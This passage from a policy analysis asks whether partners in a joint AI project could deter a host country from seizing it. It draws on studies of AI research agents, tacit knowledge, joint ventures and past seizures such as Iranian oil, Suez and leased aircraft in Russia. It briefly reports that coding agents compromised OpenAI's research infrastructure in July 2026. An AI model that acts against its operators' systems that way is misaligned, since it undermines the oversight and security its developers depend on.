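Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that nobody had scored in advance. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to GPUs and the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

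The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the human researchers, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budget. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Repeating one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems.

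The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, which may well do better. For now, their test is the best outside evidence on whether a host could hand a whole research question to its seized system, and it suggests the host could not.

Outside researchers disagree more about how much faster AI makes the people who remain. Kwa (2026), of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. He concludes that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report from February found that a staff survey on the use of models gave little evidence about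 the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

A doubling would not mean that half of the staff could leave without loss, because the full staff already had the same agents before the seizure. A rival project run by the partners would have them too. The host needs to know how much slower its research would be with the same agents and fewer people.

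### How much slower with fewer people

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on when AI can replace human researchers, divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that neither kind can easily make up for a lack of the other. Better AI can get more research out of each chip, or it can shrink the share of tasks that need people. Only the second would make up for departed staff, so a host whose models merely needed less computing power to run would still have the same shortage of researchers.

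A simpler formula gives a feel for the sizes. It follows Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit its overall pace. Let h be the share of research time that depends on people before the seizure, and f the share of equally skilled staff who stay. If the agents work as fast as before, research continues at

1 / (h/f + 1 − h)

of its former pace.

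| Research time that depends on people | A quarter of staff leave | Half leave | Nine in ten leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 97% | 91% | 53% |

The top row roughly describes Anthropic if the 26% of work that Claude leads needed no people. That assumption is generous to the host, because people still supervise this work. Even so, an American host that lost a quarter of its staff would continue at 80% of its former pace.

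In the earlier example of a year without new inputs, a host that made no progress in methods fell about five months further behind each year, on top of any loss from chips. If its research continued at 80% of the former pace, it would fall only about one month further behind each year. After seven and a half years it would be seven or eight months behind. That is unlikely to halve the project's value, so it would not deter even the patient host with 52% of the benefits. If nine in ten researchers left the project, the host would fall about four months further behind each year. Singapore, which would also lose its chip supply, would fall about eleven months behind each year in total, which might be enough to deter it.

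The formula treats all staff alike, so it understates the damage if those who leave include the few people who choose the large experiments. It also assumes that the agents don't misbehave. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A host with few experienced engineers might take longer to notice such a problem or lack the people to fix it.

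### From people to chips

A host that had the weights could easily afford the compute to run agents, which costs far less than a frontier training run. At OpenAI, a researcher in the top tenth of users accounts for more than $7,000 of model use a day at list prices. A thousand researchers using that much for 250 days a year would cost $1.75 billion, while Belfield expects a frontier run in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions.

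Experiments place the greater demand on its chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute alike, meaning that the two replace each other easily. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that neither can replace the other.

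If the first estimate is right, a host with plenty of automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips with more research effort. If the second is right, even a million copies of the seized model would achieve little without the chips to test their ideas at full scale. The data do not show which estimate is right. OpenAI calls compute a limit on progress that may become more important as other obstacles are removed, and Anthropic expects compute to determine the pace of progress almost entirely if AI can one day build its own successors.

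As automation advances, the partners get less leverage from researchers and have to rely more on chips. This changes little if Singapore is the host, because it would have to import the chips too. If the US is the host, the partners lose significant leverage, because without Taiwan they have only weak control over American chip supply.

The timing also favours the host. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. If it comes close to that date, a joint project founded now could have one within its first few years. If the partners held a usable copy of the weights, they could run the same automated researchers, and the outcome would then depend on which side had more chips. If they had no copy, recalling their staff would leave the host with the only automated researchers in the project.

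## What host-country staff learn from their partners

By the time of a seizure, the host's researchers might have worked beside the partners' researchers for years, and they would keep whatever they had learned. The host would also take over the project's documents, including its code, training recipes and records of past runs. The partners' know-how would therefore give them leverage only where it is tacit and host-country staff have not yet absorbed it.

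### Skill that documents do not convey

Collins (2001) credits the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. In Polanyi's summary, we can know more than we can tell. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance, and nobody learns to ride from a manual.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new kind of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five in North America. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Articles about the design were easy to find, but nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone. The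 laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on people from it.

The difficulty arose partly because the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

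In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins adds that nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself. The sample was small, and independent invention was possible, since two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The same pattern appears with nuclear weapons, a much larger technology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if the world stopped designing these weapons for long enough, people would partly have to reinvent them. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps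 ten to train fully. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, but the head of the project said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Pakistan reportedly received a proven bomb design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs abroad but had no working bomb after about fifteen years. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute Iraq's failure partly to a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor.

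These histories cannot show exactly how much of the delay came from missing know-how, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which takes years. Some of the designers also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both points but add that the few designers who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

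The Soviet team and the struggling laser builders in the two studies had documents but little or no contact with people who had done the work. Host-country staff on a joint AI project would have that contact every day, so the partners could not rely on keeping their know-how to themselves.

### What developers write down about training

Published reports cover much of the basic recipe for training a large model. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives the model's design, the size of its dataset, the main training settings and the number of times the run was interrupted. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes how the company trained the model to reason and two approaches that did not work. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method. But a host that seized a project would have the internal version of such reports, so what companies publish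 matters little to it.

Engineers publish some of the fixes they work out during a training run. While Google was training its PaLM model in 2022, the model's error jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. When they fed the same batches to the model at another point in training, the error did not jump, so bad data alone could not explain the problem. This remedy is now public, but an engineer who faces a fault that nobody has described still has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change the settings while thousands of chips are running.

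Faults that don't stop a training run can be harder to notice. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a guide to training them, based on its small model SmolLM3. The team had trained on a trillion tokens before it found a mistake in how its software split the model across chips, and it restarted from the beginning. Nothing had crashed, but the team became suspicious because the model was doing worse on tests than an earlier, smaller one. Someone without a sense of how good the model should have been by then might have let the run finish.

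Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the AI company Reka, wrote in 2024 about training models there. The quality of rented clusters varied more than he had expected, and some failed so often that they were barely usable. Reka could not afford to test every setting systematically, so it relied on the intuition its staff had built up in earlier jobs and needed only a small number of trial runs. His account is good evidence that experience saves compute, though he has an interest in the value of his own experience.

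AI research is probably easier to learn from a distance than bomb design. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a team that had mostly trained and worked only in China. Experiments on small models are cheap and quick, whereas a bomb designer might wait months for a test. Tacit know-how could matter even less if AI agents do more of the research, because they can record every command they run, and a host that seized the data centre would have those records.

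### Absorption in joint ventures

Some of the best measurements of how much host-country staff learn from foreign partners come from China's car industry. For decades, foreign carmakers had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company to produce cars in China. From 1994 to 2022, the government let them own at most half of the venture.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, used quality data on nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014 to test whether Chinese companies picked up their own foreign partners' particular strengths. BMW's venture with Brilliance, for example, made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW made cars that used little fuel. If the Chinese companies learned through their ventures, the cars Brilliance made by itself should have had better engines than those of other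 Chinese companies, and FAW's own cars should have used less fuel.

Chinese companies learned from their joint ventures, but the effect was small. When a joint venture's car model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than those of other Chinese companies. This learning accounted for 8.3% of the quality improvement in the partners' own models over the period.

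That figure understates how much Chinese companies learned from foreign ones, because it leaves out what spread to the whole industry. In 2001 Chinese models had 65% more malfunctions than joint-venture models, and by 2014 they had 33% more. Many things narrowed the gap, but Bai and colleagues found that workers who changed jobs carried knowledge to companies with and without a foreign partner.

They also found that absorption took years and increased with the number of cars the venture had built rather than with the Chinese company's own experience. This suggests the Chinese partners learned by watching the foreign company's methods. The earliest ventures mostly assembled imported kits, and little technology passed to the Chinese side. The government responded in 1994 by banning the kits and requiring research centres and local parts. A host government could demand similar changes if it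 thought its partners were keeping the interesting work to themselves.

Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same industry. When China introduced fuel economy standards, carmakers had to improve their technology or make worse cars. Companies with joint ventures reduced quality and price relative to companies without them. Howell argues that they did not want to compete with ventures that were earning them good money. Both studies can be right, because Bai and colleagues controlled for each model's overall quality. A company could copy its partner's strengths and still fall behind overall.

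The evidence extends beyond cars. In *International Joint Ventures and Internal versus External Technology Transfer*, Jiang, Keller and colleagues examined every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007 and found substantial technology transfer. They also found that foreign investors tended to choose Chinese partners that were already larger and more productive than other companies, which may explain part of the partners' later success.

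Companies may accept that a partner will absorb their technology because the benefits of a venture come first. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a model of American joint ventures in China in which technology leaks to the Chinese partner and to other Chinese companies. They estimate that banning these ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2%. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) summarizes the model, in which American consumption falls at first under the ban and rises later. The 1.2% figure depends on the model's assumptions, but partners in an AI project could face the same temptation to share too much in the early years, when working closely brings the most benefit.

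The US has also been the host country learning from a foreign partner. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota opened a joint factory in Fremont, California, called New United Motor Manufacturing. Toyota's production methods soon made it one of GM's best plants. GM could watch those methods every day, but took many years to apply them widely elsewhere. Seeing how a partner works doesn't guarantee that an organisation will learn to do the same, especially when it would have to change its habits.

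All of these ventures mainly manufactured products. A joint AI project would do its research in the host country, so the host's staff would see how their partners think about the next model as well as how they build the current one.

### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuge

Another joint project lost some of its most sensitive technology through a subcontractor's employee. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. In 1972 a Dutch subcontractor called FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. FDO sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo, reportedly without the required clearance. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge.

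The Dutch authorities became suspicious of A. Q. Khan, and in 1975 his employer, FDO, moved him to other work. He left for Pakistan that December with copies of centrifuge designs and information about Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan bought parts from some of those suppliers, enriched its first uranium in 1978 and could probably make enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s.

Khan took documents as well as the tacit know-how he had gained on the job, so his case doesn't clearly show how much the know-how mattered by itself. It probably helped him judge which designs, materials and suppliers were worth pursuing, but Pakistan still needed years of trial and error to make the centrifuges run reliably. A host's staff would start from a much better position, because hundreds of them would be there with permission and they would have the original machines after a seizure.

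The case also shows that limits on staff access can fail. Urenco's governments had security rules, but a subcontractor let Khan past them because it needed a translation finished. In a joint AI project, staff would face similar pressure to break the rules whenever a run failed and the person who could fix it lacked the right clearance.

### A simple model of absorption

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly absorption could weaken the partners' leverage. Let K be the share of the project's necessary know-how that host-country staff hold. They learn what they lack at a rate λ per year, and what they know goes out of date at a rate μ per year, so

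dK/dt = λ(1 − K) − μK

K stops changing when learning and obsolescence balance, which happens at

K = λ / (λ + μ)

If λ and μ are both 0.5, the host ends up with half of the know-how. If the partners restrict access so that λ falls to 0.1, it ends up with about 17%. Faster progress in the field also helps the partners. If it raises μ to 1.0 while λ stays at 0.5, the host ends up with a third.

The host's share of its partners' knowledge rises quickly toward its long-run level. Starting from nothing, with both rates at 0.5, it would reach 32% after one year and 48% after three. If the partners introduced restrictions in the fifth year, the host would already have done most of its learning, although its share would then decline as its knowledge aged.

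So far, λ has covered every way the host's researchers learn, including their own experiments, which would continue after a seizure. Suppose instead that λ has two parts, one for learning from the partners and one for the host's own work, and that a seizure removes only the first. In the table, μ stays at 0.5 and K has settled before the seizure. Limits on access reduce learning from the partners from 0.4 to 0.1.

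| Host | Learning from partners | Learning from own work | K at seizure | K one year later | K in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small host, open access | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 35% | 17% |
| Small host, limited access | 0.1 | 0.1 | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| Leading host, open access | 0.4 | 0.9 | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Leading host, limited access | 0.1 | 0.9 | 67% | 65% | 64% |

Limiting access makes a large difference to how much know-how a host like Singapore has when it seizes the project, but very little for a host like the US, where most of the know-how would come from its own researchers anyway. In both rows for the leading host, K is above 52%, the level at which the US would gain from a seizure in the one-period model of home-grown managers.

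The model represents the host's know-how as a single quantity, with every part weighted equally. In practice, a host might have 90% of the know-how and still lack the one skill that a training run depends on. The partners would do better to protect a few such skills than to slow down learning in general.

### Limits on access and what they cost

The partners could keep their most valuable work in separate teams. General Electric did this in the engine venture it began with the French company Snecma in 1974. The core of their engine came from an engine GE was developing for the American B-1 bomber, so the US government allowed the venture on condition that GE made the core in the US and shipped it to France as a sealed unit. Snecma made other parts, including the fan. Their engine became one of the best-selling in aviation, so strict separation need not ruin a joint project.

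Sealing the engine core worked partly because the core is a physical object with a clear boundary. A training method is harder to seal, because the host's engineers would run the partners' code on their own cluster. The closest equivalent would be for a partner to carry out a whole stage abroad, such as preparing the data or training the model to reason, and then deliver the result. MacAskill's plan would allow this by putting half of the compute outside the US. The host could still keep the finished data or model, but it would not learn how to make the next one.

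Separation slows down work whenever one team has a problem that another has already solved, as with the laser electrodes. It can also leave people without the context they need to work well. Richard Feynman, who ran a computing group at Los Alamos during the war, recalled that his staff solved three problems in nine months while the army would not let anyone tell them what the calculations were for. After he got permission to explain, they solved nine in three months. The group also improved its methods at the same time, and Feynman may have embellished the story, but even a small part of that slowdown would be a serious problem for a frontier project.

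A more serious drawback of locking the host's staff out of the partners' teams is that members could no longer watch each other. One reason to build AI jointly is to make sure that nobody secretly trains a model to favour one country or uses the project's chips for something else. Researchers who work on the same code have a chance of noticing this. If the host's staff were locked out, the host would want to lock out the partners' staff too. Stopping outsiders from learning how the work is done would also stop them from inspecting it.

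Rotating staff could limit how much the host country learns, with fewer drawbacks, if the partners moved the right people. Host-country staff who rotated through every team would gradually learn the whole system. It would be safer to keep them in one team and rotate the partners' own researchers, who would take what they had learned back home. But if AI researchers take even half as long as bomb designers to become useful, a two-year posting would end about six months before they reached that point.

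The partners could also insist on having their own citizens in the few posts where judgement matters most, such as the one responsible for deciding when to stop a failing run. That would preserve their leverage as long as nobody in the host country could replace those people. However, the host would probably insist on an American deputy for each crucial post, and the best way to learn such judgement is to work under someone who has it. The people in these posts would also be the first the host would try to keep, with money or by force.

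Partner researchers might hold things back. Several of the laboratories Collins studied answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet bomb designers who came to help them in the late 1950s as "mute monks", who would read but not speak. Such withholding is very hard for a host to prove, and equally hard for a partner to do without damaging a project it is paying for.

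Even formal limits on access to the partners' teams would need the host's agreement. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the US could decide most questions alone. Unless the founding agreement made staff access a major decision, the US could vote to open those teams to its own researchers at any time before a seizure.

### The partners learn too

Partner researchers who spent years in the host's data centre would also learn its methods, and could use them at home to rebuild the project after a seizure. If the host expected the partners to catch up soon, it would have less to gain by seizing the project.

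Britain had to work on the atomic bomb without its American partner after a 1946 American law ended their wartime collaboration. More than twenty people from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. They had left their written records behind, as agreed, so they helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, because nobody in the mission had done that job.

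Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, five years after it began the project, so rebuilding took longer than the original American effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that this was partly because the project had less money for producing plutonium and other government bodies would not release skilled staff. The British also had to repeat experiments whose results were in the files they had left at Los Alamos.

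Partners in an AI project could avoid that last problem by keeping up-to-date copies of the code, data and training records at home. They could also place people in every important team, so that the group that returned had all the essential skills. With enough chips, they might then rebuild much faster than Britain did. Anthropic's founders took about two years after leaving OpenAI, and they had to write their own code. But keeping copies in eight more countries would give spies more places to steal them from and make it easier for a partner to break away and build alone.

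This changes which limits make sense. In the table, a small host holds 50% of the know-how with open access and 29% with limited access. The same is true of a partner that has few researchers and is learning from the US. If separate teams would reduce the US share of the know-how by five percentage points and the partner's by 21, the partner should prefer mixed teams. If Singapore were the host, the partners would know more than the host and have more reason to keep their teams separate.

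An American host might restrict its partners' access first. US export rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the US as an export, which can require a licence. The partners would therefore need the founding agreement to guarantee their access, before their researchers had taught US staff anything.

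## Seized industries cut off from foreign experts and parts

Iran in 1951, Egypt in 1956 and Russia in 2022 took over assets that foreigners had run or maintained, and then had fewer foreign experts or parts to keep them running. Because all three governments went ahead, these cases can show how much a cut-off hurts a host, but not how often the threat of one prevents a seizure.

### Iran's oil industry, 1951 to 1954

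Iran's nationalisation law of 1 May 1951 took the southern oil fields and the giant refinery at Abadan from the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government had held 51% since 1914. A new National Iranian Oil Company took them over. The law promised existing customers the same quantities of oil as before, so its drafters seem not to have expected a boycott.

Iran lost its experts and customers when the British staff turned down jobs with the national company and the tankers left Abadan. Britain treated the oil as stolen property. As Jefroudi recounts in *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me* (2017), a history of labour in the industry, the British placed warnings in 33 newspapers and the Bank of England froze Iran's sterling balances. Germany, Sweden, Austria and Switzerland came under pressure to stop their technicians from taking jobs in Iran.

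Iranians held 58% of the salaried posts in 1949, but few of the senior ones. According to a report by the national company, they filled 36% of the posts in the lowest of Abadan's five promotable grades and 9% in the highest. The national company wanted to show that the British had held Iranians back, but foreign observers also doubted that Iranians could manage alone. In June 1951 Time magazine predicted that Iranians might keep the existing wells going but could not open new ones, and would run the refinery inefficiently.

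Iran's monthly output figures help separate the effect of losing technicians from that of losing tankers and markets. The Press' *Oilfields in Kuwait* (1951), a New Zealand newspaper report, gives average output as 2.63 million tons a month from January to May. Output was 2.50 million tons in June and 0.47 million in July, 82% below the January–May average. Papers Past's *Withdrawal of Britons* reports that the last foreign technicians left the fields only on 26 August, when 360 British staff were still at the refinery. Those staff left in October.

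Output therefore collapsed before most of the experts had gone. Papers Past's *Field Operations In Oilfields* reports that the company decided in early July to pull about 1,000 British staff back from the fields, so reduced staffing may have contributed. But the immediate cause was the closure of the refinery after the storage tanks filled up, because there were no tankers to take the oil away.

Iran's oil sales to other buyers made little difference. Jefroudi describes deals with Afghanistan, an Italian tanker and a Japanese one that came to 49,000 tons, little more than half a day's production before the crisis. The British navy seized the Italian ship. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for 1953 forecast that the shortage of tankers would keep Iran's sales to the Soviet bloc to token amounts.

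It is harder to say how much Iran could have produced if it had found buyers. Torkild Rieber, an American oil executive who advised the World Bank, thought the refinery could have made 21,000 tons instead of the 3,000 that Iran consumed. These are probably daily figures. If so, even the higher one was about a quarter of the 87,000 tons of crude that the fields had produced each day in early 1951, although the refinery had not processed all of that. The loss of experts would probably have limited production too, but Iran never sold enough oil to reach that limit.

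The industry was in good condition when foreigners returned. Experts from eight Western oil companies toured the fields for six days in February 1954 and found almost everything except transport better maintained than they had expected, though there were too few supervisors and spare parts. Rieber estimated the industry needed 425 to 500 foreign technicians, about a tenth of the 4,258 foreigners it had employed in 1949. In 1957 the industry had 510 foreign staff, so the old company had employed far more foreigners than the work required.

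The boycott cost its organisers little, which made it easier for Britain to wait. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia raised production and largely replaced Iran's oil, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Iran’s Status in the Cold War*, so the main loss was the refinery. The Mossadegh Project's *William Fraser’s Statement To AIOC Stockholders* puts the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's 1952 sales at over 32 million tons, only 3 million below 1951.

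Even so, the boycott did not by itself make Iran give the industry back. The government kept its permanent oil workers on full pay for more than two years, though many contract workers lost their jobs. American intelligence did not expect economic factors alone to bring the government down in 1953. That August, groups organised and funded by American and British intelligence overthrew it.

*The Collapse Narrative* (2019) argues that American officials backed the coup because they feared Iran would collapse without oil income, so the boycott contributed indirectly to the coup. In 1954 a consortium of Western companies took over running the industry, and BP, formerly the Anglo-Iranian company, held 40%. The partners in a US-hosted AI project would have no comparable way to change the host's government.

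### The Suez Canal, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which British and French investors owned. Ships needed pilots to guide them through the canal's 103 miles, and most of the foreign pilots stayed for seven weeks. At midnight on 14 September, 93 of them walked out. According to Time's *Nasser Reacts*, 65 pilots remained, and only 33 of them had experience of the canal.

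Egypt's opponents also applied financial pressure. Shipowners kept paying 60% of the tolls into the old company's accounts or blocked accounts, and insurers raised their rates for the canal by 150%. At least a dozen ships sailed around Africa instead.

Some Egyptians had learned the work at the old company, but few had reached senior rank. Time's *Under New Management* reports that only three Egyptian pilots had a first-class rating. With four Greeks who stayed, Egypt had seven pilots whom the old company would have trusted with big ships.

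Traffic held roughly steady after the pilots walked out. Time magazine counted 2,432 ships since the seizure, 301 of them in the week or so after the walkout. If that later count covered seven days, the average was about 43 ships a day both before and after the walkout. If it covered six or eight days, the later average was 50 or 38, so a small dip is possible. Egypt cut daily convoys from the usual three to two for a few days, then restored the third.

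These figures begin after the seizure, when some ships had already started to avoid the canal. A newsreel commentary from that September, held by Learning on Screen, says Egypt had enough pilots for "the reduced traffic", so the diversions may have made the pilots' task easier. In January 1957 a British minister told Parliament that there were no official statistics on British sailings through the canal in the month before the war (Hansard, 1957).

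Egypt recruited replacements who could already handle ships. Fifteen pilots arrived from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia, and Egypt planned to put 60 more Egyptians to work after a month's training. Within a week of the walkout, 50 to 60 volunteers from several countries were training on the canal.

Time's correspondent watched a lesson on an Italian supertanker. Ibrahim el Shiaty, an Egyptian with ten years on the Suez Canal, gave the orders on the bridge while a German who had piloted ships on the Kiel Canal took notes. The trip took ten hours, and the captain said his previous one had taken 18. But it was Shiaty's third full-length trip in five days, a pace he could not have kept up for long.

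The test ran uninterrupted for only about six weeks, and it began in perfect weather. At the end of October, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Egypt sank ships in the canal, closing it for five months, but kept control of it afterwards, according to the Imperial War Museums account.

Nothing suggests that the loss of the foreign pilots did lasting damage to the Suez Canal's operation. In May 1958, a member of Parliament asked why more ships were using the canal than when the pilots left. The minister did not dispute this and replied that he knew of no British pilots who wanted to work for the Egyptians (Hansard, 1958).

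### Leased aircraft in Russia since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying 515 aircraft leased from foreign companies, worth about $10 billion in total. Owners had 77 jets impounded abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In March, the Russian government allowed airlines to register foreign aircraft in Russia and keep them. *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, says 407 of the 515 stayed.

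Western governments had already banned supplies to Russian airlines when Russia decided to keep the aircraft, so the threat of losing those supplies could no longer deter it. Sri Lanka was in the same position in 1963, after the US cut off its aid.

The sanctions covered new aircraft, spare parts, maintenance and insurance, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti (*«Аэрофлоту» нужно $100 млн для завершения страхового урегулирования по бортам*, 2026). Boeing, Airbus and the engine makers GE and Pratt & Whitney stopped providing parts, maintenance and technical support, according to Michigan Public (2022). Technical support would normally include updates to manuals and software, but most of the problems airlines have reported involve missing parts.

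Russian airlines knew how to run Western aircraft. DW's *Sanctions* describes how they adopted Western maintenance schedules and safety standards while replacing their Soviet fleets. But Russia had not learned to build substitutes in any quantity. Foreign-made aircraft carried 95% of its air traffic, and its own Superjet relied on Western components. Russia has since halved its production plans for the Tu-214, one of the intended replacements, according to UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing*.

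Russian airlines bought some parts through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Re: Russia cites an analysis of customs data by Proekt and The New York Times, which found over 5,000 shipments of American and European parts, worth more than $40 million, in the first eight months of 2022. Airlines also took parts from other aircraft. By August 2022 they were dismantling an almost new Airbus A350 and a Superjet, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Moscow Times (2022).

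The Russian government had planned to take some foreign aircraft partly apart so that two thirds of the country's whole fleet could keep flying until 2025. Later, Aeroflot agreed to take cargo aircraft from Volga-Dnepr only for their parts, in a deal that RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse* values at about $130 million.

Russian airlines kept flying the seized aircraft at first. Airbus's chief executive said they flew the company's jets more in the second half of 2022 than before the pandemic, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian airlines continue operations with western made fleet*. But the fleet was already shrinking. Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni, in *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*, counted 17% fewer aircraft in service after the first year, a fall that includes jets impounded abroad.

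The decline since then seems to have been slow. Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft in use in February 2022, or 1,213 without the impounded jets. Ukrainian intelligence later counted 1,088 operational aircraft, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia set to lose nearly 30% of its aircraft by 2030*. If that count dates from 2025, the loss averaged about 3% a year. The two counts may define the fleet differently, but the rate is well below the 9% a year at which seizure stops being worthwhile for the patient host with 52% of the benefits.

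In the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at 11 large Russian airlines were out of action, according to Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet*. That is 19%, against about 10% in a normal summer, so the airlines had roughly nine tenths of the working aircraft they would normally have. Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) attributes a fall in passenger traffic in 2025 to the smaller fleet.

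Several forecasts had been far more pessimistic. RBC-Ukraine cited intelligence estimates that the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026. An expert quoted in The Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year Russian airlines have lost nearly 60* thought most foreign-made aircraft might be in their last year of operation. Partners who cut off an AI host could likewise be wrong to expect a quick collapse.

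A government that tolerates more danger can keep old equipment in use for longer, and in Russia airline safety may have suffered more than fleet size. Incidents involving Russian airlines' aircraft rose about fourfold in 2025, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Санкційний лізинг*. The outlet is Ukrainian and may be inclined to stress the harm from sanctions, but Russian records may also omit incidents. A former pilot for the airline Nordwind described repeated problems in a Boeing 737's engine compartment during start-up that nobody had officially recorded.

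Some aircraft owners eventually got money from Russia. Under what Russian airlines call insurance settlement, the foreign owner gives up its claims and a Russian state company becomes the new owner. Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026) reports 145 such settlements in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The National Wealth Fund supplied almost 297 billion roubles for deals in 2023. By mid-2026, Aeroflot had settled claims on 113 of its 271 foreign aircraft and S7 on 47 of 105, according to Kommersant's *С деньгами на вылет*.

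Russia had a practical reason to pay, because a settlement ends an aircraft's double registration and lets the airline use the plane freely on the international routes still open. An American host with a lot of business abroad might also feel pressure to compensate its partners, whatever happened to its chip supply.

Other owners recovered money from their own insurers. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled that war-risk policies covered the losses. The Irish company AerCap and other lessors received more than $1 billion for 147 aircraft. About 200 aircraft remain in dispute, and Russia's transport ministry plans to let airlines keep them until the end of 2028.

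### What made withdrawal hurt

| | Iran's oil | Suez Canal | Aircraft in Russia | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the cut-off | Output down 82% in July 1951 | No clear fall in traffic | About a tenth fewer working aircraft than normal in 2026 | Falls behind the frontier |
| Rate of wear | Slow | Very slow | About 3% of the fleet a year | 3 to 9% of chips a year |
| Supply from third parties | Few tankers or buyers | Pilots from several countries | Parts through intermediaries | Some chips, but too few for a frontier cluster |
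| Learning the skill | Years for senior posts | A month for trained seamen | Easier to operate than to build | Easier to run models than to train better ones |
| Technical change | Slow | Very slow | Slow | Very fast |

Access to third-party supply explains these results better than the number of experts who left. Egypt lost 59% of its pilots but could hire others elsewhere, and it kept the ships moving. Russia could buy or strip enough parts for most of its fleet. Iran could not replace the tankers and buyers, and its output collapsed while many of its British technicians were still in the country.

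A host that seized an AI data centre could probably find spare parts, as Russia did, because accelerators are small and valuable. Expanding the data centre would be much harder. The $40 million that Russia spent on recorded shipments in eight months would buy only about 1,250 H100s at their 2024 list price, far too few for a frontier training run.

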